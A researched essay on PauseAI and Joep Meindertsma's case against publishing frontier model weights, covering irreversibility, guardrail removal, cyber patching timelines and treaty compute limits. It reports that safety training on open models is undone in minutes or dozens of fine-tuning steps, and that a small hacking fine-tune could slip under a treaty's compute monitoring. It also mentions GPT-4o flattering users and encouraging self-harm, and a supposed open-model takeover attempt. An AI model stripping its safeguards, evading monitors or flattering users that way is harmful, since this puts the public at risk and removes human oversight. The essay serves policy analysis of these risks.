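# Joep Meindertsma and PauseAI's case against releasing the weights of frontier AI models

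## Meindertsma, PauseAI and what it means to release a model's weights

In May 2023, the Dutch software developer Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to training the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. PauseAI also wants governments to stop companies from publishing models with dangerous capabilities. A company publishes a model by releasing its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

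Chinese companies now release open-weight models that trail the best American systems by only months, and governments have begun to ask whether to allow this. In the summer of 2026, the US administration was considering closer scrutiny of these models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies responded with an open letter opposing "premature restrictions", according to *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

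### The founder and the organisation

Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), a podcast interview, introduces Meindertsma as a database engineer who co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for involving citizens in public decisions, and who runs Ontola, a software firm that aims to give people more control over their data. His GitHub profile lists first his work on Atomic Data, a specification for modelling and exchanging data, and on AtomicServer, the open-source program that implements it. He and his colleagues also built a search engine for the meeting documents of Dutch public bodies, which more than 220 municipalities and provinces have joined. "I like using AI, and I build AI tools", he writes on his GitHub profile, but he wants to prevent superintelligence in the near future, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically everything.

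Meindertsma objects to releasing model weights even though he gives his own code away and has much in common with supporters of open models. James Landay, a director of the Stanford institute and an advocate of fully open models, wants people to be able to run AI on their own machines and carry their personal data from one platform to the next. Atomic Data serves much the same purpose. This doesn't make Meindertsma right about AI, but it does mean his objection can't be dismissed as a dislike of openness or a lack of experience with it.

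For about seven years, Meindertsma saw AI safety as an abstract problem that interested him but that other people would fix later. He told Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, that after OpenAI launched GPT-4 he cried every few days for perhaps two months. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold and started the organisation in Utrecht. Seven people came to the first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

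PauseAI has since gained a legal entity and a staff. Its *Legal Information* gives 13 February 2024 as the founding date of Stichting PauseAI, the Dutch foundation behind the group, and lists Meindertsma as chairman of the foundation's unpaid three-person board. He no longer runs the organisation; its chief executive is Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer. In their 2026 appeal for funds, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes put the group's total budget since 2023 at about $600,000. They report a presence in more than 15 countries and a largest protest of 300 people, in London. For comparison, PauseAI told its newsletter readers in September 2025 that AI lobbyists had announced spending of over $100 million against regulation.

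Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which PauseAI lists among its national chapters. These chapters run their own campaigns while the global organisation coordinates. Da Rui and Fournes distinguish the two more sharply, calling PauseAI US a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach. A policy page from either organisation is therefore poor evidence of what the other wants.

### Three kinds of access

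A language model consists of a fairly short program and an enormous file of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's output is good enough, and what the model can do afterwards depends on the file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, according to Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter. At one byte per number, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running a model of that size takes a set of expensive chips, which people can rent, but training it takes a data centre and a great deal of money.

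A developer can keep the model's weights private and let customers send requests to its servers. It can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Or it can publish the weights together with the training data and code, which makes the model open source in the strict sense. In practice, these options differ in who can do what with the model afterwards.

| Form of access | Who can monitor use | Who can withdraw access | Who can change the model |
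|---|---|---|---|
| Through the company's servers | The company, which receives every request | The company, or a government that gives it an order | The company; customers only as far as it lets them |
| Open weights | Whoever runs a given copy; the developer sees only what passes through its own servers | Nobody, once copies have spread | Anyone with a copy can train it further; only the developer has what it takes to rebuild it |
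| Full open source | As with open weights | As with open weights | Anyone with a copy, and anyone with enough computing power can rebuild it from the start |

In 2026 the first kind of access ended completely for two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, when a US Commerce Department export-control order forced the American company Anthropic to take them offline. Anyone who worries about dangerous models can take comfort that these could be shut off. Landay instead saw the order as a preview of how access to closed models could become a bargaining chip in a trade dispute, with the people who rely on them caught up in it.

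No such order could reach every copy of an open-weight model. If Moonshot closed its own Kimi service, every copy on someone else's machine would keep working. The think tank CFG distinguishes open weights from ordinary open-source software for this reason. In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, CFG points out that nobody can recall released weights and that users can, with minimal effort, strip out the safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests.

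The developer's one remaining control is the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 has terms that change when someone builds the model into a product. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, judged this condition incompatible with the accepted definition of open source. But a licence restrains only people who intend to obey it or whom the developer can find and sue, so it does little against a criminal with a copy on a private machine.

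Open weights also give the user less than the word "open" suggests. Someone with a copy can adjust the weights but, as Lawfare notes, cannot retrain the model from scratch without the training data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, made the same complaint in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* about a model that Meta released in August 2026. He conceded that users can adapt the model to some degree, but said they cannot find out how it came to be the way it is. Landay calls this "open distribution" and sets a far higher bar, the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. To meet it, a developer has to release the code, the tools and the training data, or at least an account of the data thorough enough for outsiders to audit.

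The difference between open weights and full open source is large for a scientist but small for someone who fears misuse, because a working model can't be recalled after either kind of release. Full open source adds to the risk by also disclosing how the model was made, though this lets outsiders check what went into it. PauseAI's policy text uses the term "open-sourcing". Taken strictly, that would exempt nearly every powerful downloadable model, since their makers seldom publish the training data. But the measure's stated purpose is to keep dangerous models from being available, so PauseAI must mean open weights too.

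Weights can also get out without the company deciding to publish them. Meindertsma cites the case of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta offered in 2023 to researchers who asked for it. Within a couple of weeks, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish recalled in AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network, where anyone in the world could download them. After that, Meta could no more monitor or recall the model than if it had published the weights itself.

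*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a tiered approach to open-weight release instead of a choice between publishing and withholding. Its reason is that people often treat openness as a goal in itself when nobody has established the conditions for releasing weights safely.

### How far open-weight models trail in late 2026

The newest measurement dates from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind.

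Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. It compared the gap in scores to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla also estimated a four-month lag for Chinese models in a September report, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap seems to have narrowed during the year. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Interconnects judged that the lag had shrunk to about three to five months, from earlier estimates of six to nine.

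The lag varies by skill and is longer for computer security. Barry reported in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that the best open-weight model for security, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The security figure is the most relevant to Meindertsma, who told Greenberg that he tends to focus on the danger of AI that finds unknown flaws in software. With a lag of that length, anyone with the hardware can do by autumn what only a company's customers could do in spring.

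The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law on releasing weights would not bind the companies that publish them.

### Who has said what, and when

In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander looked for the leaders of the campaign against open weights but found no one who admitted to leading it. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that some supporters of open models suspect a loose alliance of AI safety advocates, including pause activists, and he thought this was a reasonable inference. It goes further than what PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, has said himself.

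Meindertsma's fullest statement is his interview with Greenberg, published on 25 April 2024. Three passages bear on open weights. In one, he brings up the Llama leak to argue that testing models before release is not enough, because a dangerous model is already a danger while it sits on a company's servers. That is a reason not to train the model, since a ban on publishing weights would not stop someone from stealing them.

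Elsewhere in the conversation he defends the vagueness of his proposal by saying that "pressing pause is a reversible option", whereas reaching superhuman intelligence is not. The irreversible step he has in mind is building a superhuman AI, regardless of who holds its weights afterwards.

Meindertsma comes closest to the open-weights dispute when he discusses the view, which he attributes to people who want AI development to go faster (accelerationists), that everyone should have their own superintelligence. He thinks a world with many superintelligences would be extremely unstable and would soon collapse into a world with one. Publishing the weights of a superintelligence would be an obvious way to create a world with many, but he does not make that connection himself. He says that a pause should last until people know how to distribute the power properly, and that he would rather see a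 single organisation under democratic control build superintelligence than OpenAI or DeepMind.

Nowhere in the interview does he call for a ban on open weights. The pause he describes applies only to the largest models.

In July 2025 he gave another long interview, published by Corporate Crime Reporter as *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*. He called for an international pause and formal supervision of AI chip buyers, similar to the inspections that countries accept when they acquire uranium enrichment equipment. The online article does not mention open weights. On his undated GitHub profile, he says that he lobbies for "halting frontier AI development", but he does not mention the release of weights there either.

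The explicit demand comes from PauseAI, whose page *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, which has no date or named author, includes a ban on open-sourcing dangerous models among its examples of how to regulate deployment. The organisation's treaty proposal, in the version of 9 October 2024, would require an international agency's approval for deployment but does not mention open weights by name (PauseAI, 2024). In its *FAQ*, PauseAI promises that almost all existing AI, and most future models, would remain legal.

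Meindertsma founded PauseAI and chairs the board of its foundation, so he probably supports the measure on its website, but that is an inference, since the words are PauseAI's. The website may cover the measure so briefly because PauseAI campaigns mainly on something else. Da Rui and Fournes write that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a carefully hedged portfolio of policies. PauseAI chose to make that demand about training, which left the release of weights as a secondary issue.

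## The argument that a release cannot be undone

Neither PauseAI nor Meindertsma has written out the case against releasing weights from beginning to end. PauseAI's *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models* comes closest. There the organisation names three conditions for a disaster: a model becomes able to find unknown software flaws, bad actors get hold of it (open-sourcing is one of the routes), and nobody patches the flaws in time. Extending this to other dangers, and adding that a release is permanent, gives an argument with four premises:

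1. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they then do with the model.
3. The model can help someone cause a catastrophe, or will be able to after people have improved it.
4. The people who would have to protect against this adapt too slowly.

If all four hold for a model, its developer should not publish the weights. Every open-weight release is permanent and has safeguards that users can remove, including the many releases that are harmless, so the disagreement over which models to withhold is mostly about what a model can do and how fast defenders can respond.

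### Published weights cannot be recalled

Hardly anyone disputes that a release cannot be undone. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and opposes a ban on open weights, accepts it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also accepted it in its 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

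After a release, a government can still limit the use of a very large model by ordering commercial data centres, where such models mostly run, to stop running it. NTIA noted that takedown requests work better against large, heavily used models than against small ones. A model the size of Kimi K3 could therefore become much harder to use, but anyone who kept a copy and had enough chips could still run it, so the order would hinder hobbyists more than hostile states.

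### Safeguards come off, and nobody is watching

In the spring of 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested the safeguards in open-weight models. The Irish Times reprinted the Financial Times' account as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times used a free tool and no specialist hardware to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. Altered models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The tool's maker said that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

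Google replied that this is a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its own rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it does not release models it judges a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. The tests show that the altered models will answer, but not whether the answers were correct or more useful to a criminal than what a library offers.

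Safeguards on closed models also fail, but the company running the model can fix the problem in ways that don't work on a copy on someone else's machine. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that people had "jailbroken" virtually every language model ever released, which means getting it to break its rules with the right prompts. A supporter of open weights could argue that keeping the weights private therefore gains little. But a company that finds a jailbreak in its closed model can screen for it, retrain the model or close the customer's account.

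Casper and colleagues, whose paper lists 16 open technical challenges, give little reason to think that existing methods can produce lasting safeguards. Hostile retraining undoes ordinary safety training within dozens of steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Researchers who invent sturdier methods often report that these withstand thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars.

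Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, at least for whole fields of science. The programmer who blogs as antirez considers this strong protection, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and so cannot easily learn a missing field from documents supplied later. But in an experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a text containing the answer. They know of no test, however, of whether such a model could match one trained on the material at a complicated real task, and human novices with a search engine do worse than experts. For hacking, the approach may not work at all, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

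Few developers report trying to make their models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned some curation of training data, one (gpt-oss) reported tests against tampering, and none mentioned training to resist it.

### What a released model can do, and what it adds

Meindertsma told Greenberg that GPT-4 became far more powerful when people connected it to other software and gave it a long-term memory, and that nobody can predict which additions will come next. A test of the bare model before release can therefore miss abilities that it will have a year later. He was arguing against relying on tests of any model, open or closed, but the point has more force for open weights because the developer of a closed model can test the improved system again and restrict it.

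PauseAI gives an example: researchers discovered that GPT-4 could hack websites on its own 18 months after its training had finished.

A developer can reduce the problem by attacking its own model before release. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before releasing it, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this approach looks sensible but that the standard of comparison keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

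OpenAI was measuring marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools and information. The main objection to the case against open weights rests on this concept, which NTIA defined precisely in 2024. A risk counts as marginal if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. A government applying this test would not ban a model for repeating information found in a textbook.

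However, comparing each new model only with earlier releases can hide how much the danger has grown. If every model is 10% more dangerous than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the danger is about 2.6 times what it was. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

In 2024 the agency found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It also noted that proof of danger might arrive only after a dangerous model had been released.

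That finding describes the models of 2024. Casper and colleagues note that by 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all reporting that their models were approaching critical risk thresholds. But a closed model's nearing a threshold doesn't show how much more harm an open one would do, and Casper and colleagues say this is unclear.

The disagreement about biological weapons is partly about what makes an attack difficult. NTIA pointed out that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Scott Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups is zero, and that agents such as anthrax don't scale. Amodei, who is more worried, fears that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available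 materials. He wants mandatory testing to settle the question instead of a decision in advance. They could both be right, since Alexander is describing past attackers and Amodei is worried about future models.

There is less doubt about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of critical flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. PauseAI's *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet* calls it the first model whose open release would pose a credible risk of "civilisational catastrophe". The flaws are good evidence of the model's hacking ability, but the catastrophe is a forecast that depends on how quickly people can repair their software.

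### Whether defenders adapt too slowly

Meindertsma's example is the zero-day, a flaw that a program's makers don't yet know about. In 2024 he estimated that one cost roughly $100,000, so few people could afford to mount a serious attack. By his count, Stuxnet, the virus aimed at Iran's nuclear facilities, used seven zero-days, worth $700,000, and he thought large governments had probably made it. He then imagined an AI that could find such flaws for a few cents each. At ten cents each, the seven used in Stuxnet would cost 70 cents.

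AI makes flaws easier to find for defenders as well as attackers, and Meindertsma accepted that most people are on the defenders' side. But once a flaw is found, someone has to write and publish a fix, and then users have to install it. He thought this takes a couple of weeks on average.

Suppose an attacker needs *a* days to exploit a flaw and defenders need *d* days to patch it. If both sides get the AI on the same day, systems stay exposed for *d* − *a* days. If the patch takes 14 days and the attack takes one, they are exposed for 13 days. Making flaws easier to find does not shorten this period, and it multiplies the number of flaws open at once.

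PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* is more pessimistic and says that patching can take months. It adds that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, whereas defenders have to find them all. This second advantage is weaker when both sides use the same model on the same code, because defenders can then find most of the flaws an attacker would, although they still have to fix them all.

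The events of 2026 support much of the worry about patching. *AI Found 100,000 Software Flaws This Year* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from Wired showing that the public database of flaws gained more than 17,000 entries in October, up from fewer than 5,000 a year earlier. The 100,000 in the title includes every flaw recorded that year, not only those found by AI. Microsoft's November release alone addressed about 1,093 flaws, its second month in a row above 1,000, according to *Patching under AI pressure* (myITforum, 2026).

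Patching too quickly may also cause damage. In mid-November, outages struck Microsoft, several banks, Apple and a classified network of the US National Security Agency. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists the official explanations, including a network upgrade, a router and a software release. Wired argued that the rush to patch was a shared cause.

These numbers can also support the other side. Microsoft has fixed the flaws that appear in its monthly release, so a large number of patches means that defenders are overworked but also that they are finding flaws. The figures don't separate the effect of open-weight models from that of closed ones, either.

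### How much a six-month lead is worth

PauseAI says AI could "dramatically improve cybersecurity everywhere" if a company uses a new model to find software flaws, tells the people who maintain the software and gives them enough time to fix them before release. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos, giving early access to a group of companies that included Microsoft, Google and Cisco. PauseAI called the programme damage control for a crisis that Anthropic had created. A reader objected in the comments that competitors would have built a similar model within months, so a head start for defenders would prevent a lot of harm.

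A head start of *L* days cuts the exposure to *d* − *a* − *L*. If patching takes two weeks, as Meindertsma supposed, a six-month lead is far more than enough.

Scott Alexander relies on a lead of that length, though for a different danger. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that if closed models are safe and open ones try to take over, the closed ones will have had about six months to warn people and help them prepare. The lead is roughly that long in computer security but shorter in general ability. His reply also depends on the closed models being safe, which he says nobody yet knows how to ensure.

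What the lead is worth depends on how long each defence takes.

| Danger | Time defenders need | Is a lead of three to seven months enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in ordinary software | A couple of weeks (Meindertsma) to some months (PauseAI) | Usually, if defenders can use the better model |
| Flaw in embedded devices or old industrial systems | Perhaps forever, as many may never get a patch (PauseAI) | No |
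| Engineered pandemic virus | Several years in the best case (Amodei) | No |

Access matters as much as time, because maintainers without access get no head start. antirez complains that maintainers of open-source software outside the special programmes can't find all the flaws they otherwise could, while other people can. This is the best security argument for releasing weights, but it also supports giving maintainers revocable accounts on a closed model.

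Alexander expects the first crimes committed with open models to cause modest harm, such as some billions of dollars in damage from hacking, or an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He thinks governments would then panic and ban open weights long before anything worse happened. But such a ban would only stop future releases. The model that did the damage would stay in circulation, along with every other model already published. Alexander could reply that a model able to cause only modest harm is tolerable even if it is permanent. That would be true if its abilities stayed fixed, but Meindertsma's point about tools and memory is that a model's abilities change after release.

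Alexander himself points out another weakness, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a large attack may become possible before any small one has served as a warning. But he thinks it more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they become deadlier, and that hacking will have alarmed everyone by then.

### Does the asymmetry carry over to weights?

Meindertsma's remark that a pause is reversible, unlike superhuman AI, was about building superintelligence. The comparison is even stronger when applied to publishing weights, because it then doesn't depend on any theory about superintelligence. A company that withholds its weights today can still publish them next year, but it can't take them back once they are published.

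The stakes carry over less well. Let *p* be the chance that a model proves dangerous, *H* the harm its release would do if it did, *V* the benefit of releasing it and *c* the loss from waiting to find out. Releasing now is worth *V* − *pH* on average. Waiting, and then releasing the model only if it is safe, is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *c* on average. So waiting is better when *p*(*H* − *V*) is greater than *c*.

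If *H* is human extinction, as Meindertsma fears from superintelligence, even a tiny *p* justifies a long wait. For a model that helps criminals break into computers, *H* is large but limited, and whether to wait depends on the numbers. With a 1% chance of danger and a harm 50 times the benefit, waiting is worthwhile if the loss from waiting is less than about half the benefit. If the harm would be only twice the benefit, at the same 1% chance, that loss must be less than a hundredth of the benefit.

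The calculation also depends on people learning something while they wait. The lag between closed and open models helps them learn, because by the time an open model is released, a closed model with the same abilities has usually been in use for months. NTIA suggested using the leading closed models as an early indicator of what open ones would soon be able to do.

Lifting a pause may also be harder than Meindertsma's remark implies. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* concedes that a pause could last too long. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that if fear of AI keeps growing, all AI development could become taboo or illegal, and people would lose its benefits, including help against other threats to their survival. PauseAI proposes stating in advance that development should resume once it becomes possible to build provably safe AI.

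But Meindertsma told Greenberg that he was not convinced anyone could build such a system and didn't know exactly how to define one. A pause that lasts until that condition is met might never end. It is easier to write a workable condition for releasing a single model's weights, such as the head start for patching that PauseAI itself has suggested.

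## How control over release fits PauseAI's treaty proposal

PauseAI divides the life of an AI model into four stages: hardware and algorithms, training, deployment, and use. It numbers its levels of regulation in the opposite order, from use (level 1) back to hardware and algorithms (level 4), because it believes earlier intervention gives more safety. The ban on open-sourcing dangerous models belongs to level 2, which covers deployment.

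### Why PauseAI wants more than a ban on release

Level 1 covers the use of AI models. PauseAI's examples are bans on dangerous instructions and on programs such as AutoGPT, which let a model act on its own. PauseAI expects these rules to offer little protection because they depend on potentially millions of users obeying them.

At level 2, governments regulate deployment, which PauseAI defines as sharing a trained model with the public. Developers would have to let testers try to break or abuse a model before deploying it, and could not deploy or open-source one with dangerous capabilities. Responsibility then rests with a few developers instead of millions of users. Publishing the weights removes that advantage, because governments can then rely only on the level 1 rules.

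Level 3 applies to training. A developer might need a licence or a proof of safety before starting, and governments could cap the size of training runs, including later runs that modify a finished model. At level 4, governments would limit the distribution of training chips and the publication of new training methods. PauseAI considers these two levels far more reliable than a level 2 ban, under which a company may still create a dangerous model that could then leak or escape control inside the laboratory.

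Meindertsma made much the same argument to Clearer Thinking when Greenberg asked about President Biden's executive order on AI. He called the order's tests before release a good thing but not enough. He feared a leak like Llama's, and also that something might go wrong inside the laboratory.

The leak supports a narrower conclusion than Meindertsma drew, because Meta had already given copies of the weights to researchers. It is weak evidence about weights that never leave a company's servers. But a single theft has the same result as publication, so his argument doesn't require leaks to be common.

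### What the treaty would require

PauseAI publicly demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, which da Rui and Fournes eventually want to secure through a binding international treaty. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI asks all UN member states to sign the treaty and set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Every deployment would need the new agency's approval, as would every new training run for models above a certain size, for example a billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights).

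A stricter rule would apply to general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Nobody could train one without a guarantee that it was safe. A model would fall under this rule if it met any one of three conditions:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation;
- its developer or the agency can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

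PauseAI added the third condition because better data, algorithms or ways of running a model can make smaller models dangerous too. Two well-known open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, show why the treaty would need it, since both are below the compute limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites Epoch AI figures of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training gpt-oss-120b and about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well above the size limit.

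PauseAI concedes that a cap on capabilities is tricky to enforce, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Deployment approval avoids part of this difficulty, since the agency would test a finished model.

The October 2024 text has no separate clause on weights, so a developer would need the agency's approval for deployment to publish them, just as it would to offer a model through its own servers. PauseAI expects the list of dangerous capabilities to change as AI improves. If the agency added a capability to the list, it could order a company to shut down a model on its servers, but it could not recall weights that had already been published. It would therefore need a stricter test for publication, with a margin for what people might later get the model to do.

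PauseAI revised the proposal in February 2025 and stopped using GPT-4 as the point of comparison. The third condition became an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which was roughly GPT-4's score. The limits on parameters and FLOP stayed the same, and the proposal still had no clause on weights. PauseAI had also lost patience with summits, which it said had produced nothing legally binding. It now wanted a faster treaty process that included both the United States and China and that no single country could veto.

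In the April 2026 version, PauseAI calls the agency the AI Safety Agency. This version also lets a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system, even a safe one, and object to the instructions or values its developers had given it. This power would be useless if the developer published the weights, because anyone with a copy could change the instructions and values. So the veto implies a ban on publishing the weights of a superhuman system, even if the agency found it safe.

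### A hypothetical modification

Suppose that a company has published a model more capable than GPT-4, which it trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone downloads the weights and uses another 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the treaty's compute threshold, to make the model better at breaking into computers. These amounts of compute are realistic.

To find forbidden training, PauseAI would track chip sales and look for the power use and special buildings that large clusters need. That should work for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. But Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, though they would take 20 years to reach 10²⁵. An agency watching for huge data centres would therefore miss the modification.

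The treaty would still forbid the hacker's training run. The capability rule covers the altered model, and so does the compute rule if the agency counts the original training. Taken literally, the rule that training runs for models above a billion parameters need approval would also cover it, along with a vast number of harmless modifications by hobbyists. The agency would have the authority to stop the hacker but no practical way to find out about the run. Its best chance to intervene is before publication, while one company still holds the weights, and this is the main reason a treaty about training also needs to control release.

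The compute threshold also becomes less useful over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve fast enough for developers to reach the same capability with about a sixth as much compute each year. At that rate, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10²⁵ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, two years later.

The rate is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models directly and finds a median of about tenfold a year, but the individual results range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

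| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years for what once took 10²⁵ | Time on sixteen H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | A little over two years |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²³ | Nearly seven months |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10²³ | About ten weeks |

These times include only the arithmetic, and a large model may need more chips just to fit in memory. Even so, at the two faster rates, a group with $500,000 of hardware could do in under a year what the treaty was meant to reserve for supervised data centres.

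*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which Meindertsma co-wrote with seven others, acknowledges that better algorithms would soon make any fixed compute threshold outdated. It proposes that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the threshold, which the panel could lower whenever a model matched earlier performance on a broad set of tests using less compute.

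This would help with future training runs but not with a model published while the threshold was still too high.

### Liability and limits on publishing algorithms

Two other measures in PauseAI's proposal would affect openness, though neither mentions weights. One would hold the creators of AI models liable for crimes that people commit with those models. PauseAI wants this to give developers a stronger incentive to make their models safe.

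Liability would be a greater risk for open-weight developers. A company that runs its own model can cut off a criminal, which limits the damage it might have to pay for, but one that has published the weights could face new claims for as long as anyone kept a copy. A cautious company might therefore stop publishing weights even if no law forbade it.

How far this liability extends depends on who counts as the creator of a modified model. If a criminal removes the safeguards and trains the model to write malware, a court could hold the original company responsible, and the company would then pay for changes it had no means of preventing. If the court held only the person who altered the model responsible, the company would have little reason to worry about what others do with its weights. PauseAI's proposal doesn't settle which of them would be liable. Liability would also have little effect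 on a developer whose assets are beyond the reach of the victims' courts.

The other measure would limit the publication of training algorithms and improvements to how models run. This would restrict openness more than a ban on releasing weights, because it would also cover scientific papers and code. PauseAI gives the Transformer, the design behind nearly all recent language models, as an example. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

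For open weights, the proposal's most important measure may be its limit on improvements to how models run. PauseAI warns that some of these improvements could drastically change what people can do with existing models. Nobody can recall models whose weights have been published, so restricting the improvements is one of the few ways left to keep those models from becoming more dangerous.

Limits on publishing forbidden algorithms would be hard to enforce, and PauseAI admits that hardware is easier to trace than software. In the 2024 and 2025 versions of its proposal, it suggested treating these algorithms much as governments treat illegal pornography. In the 2026 version, it compares them with dangerous research in biosecurity, where it says limits on publication have worked quite well. The newer comparison fits better, because both fields involve a fairly small number of specialists. Scher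 and colleagues, who want similar restrictions, think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. But researchers elsewhere can rediscover an algorithm independently, so such limits would probably slow its spread rather than stop it.

### Weights that already exist

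PauseAI would keep almost all existing AI legal, so a treaty signed tomorrow would leave today's open-weight models on the machines of everyone who has downloaded them. Khawam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about export law in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He thinks export law can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

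Scher and colleagues deal with the problem more directly. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that opposes developing superintelligence until it can be made safe. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, this extra margin would last about 15 months. They count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many with published weights.

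The draft accepts that people will use these models and tries to prevent large modifications instead. It bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train older models further, and requires monitoring above 10²² FLOP. The hypothetical hacker's run would use exactly 10²² FLOP, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than that.

MIRI also explains why a treaty would be better before a dangerous release than after one. Its draft mostly controls training. If a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also have to control its use, which MIRI expects to require more invasive measures. People who dislike surveillance of private computers therefore have their own reason to want caution about releases now.

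Someone can support a pause and still reject this reasoning. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) wants governments to stop frontier development but says this does not require banning open weights. He argues that current open-weight models are not intelligent enough to start improving themselves, and that laboratories behind the frontier lack the computing power to use them for this. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models.

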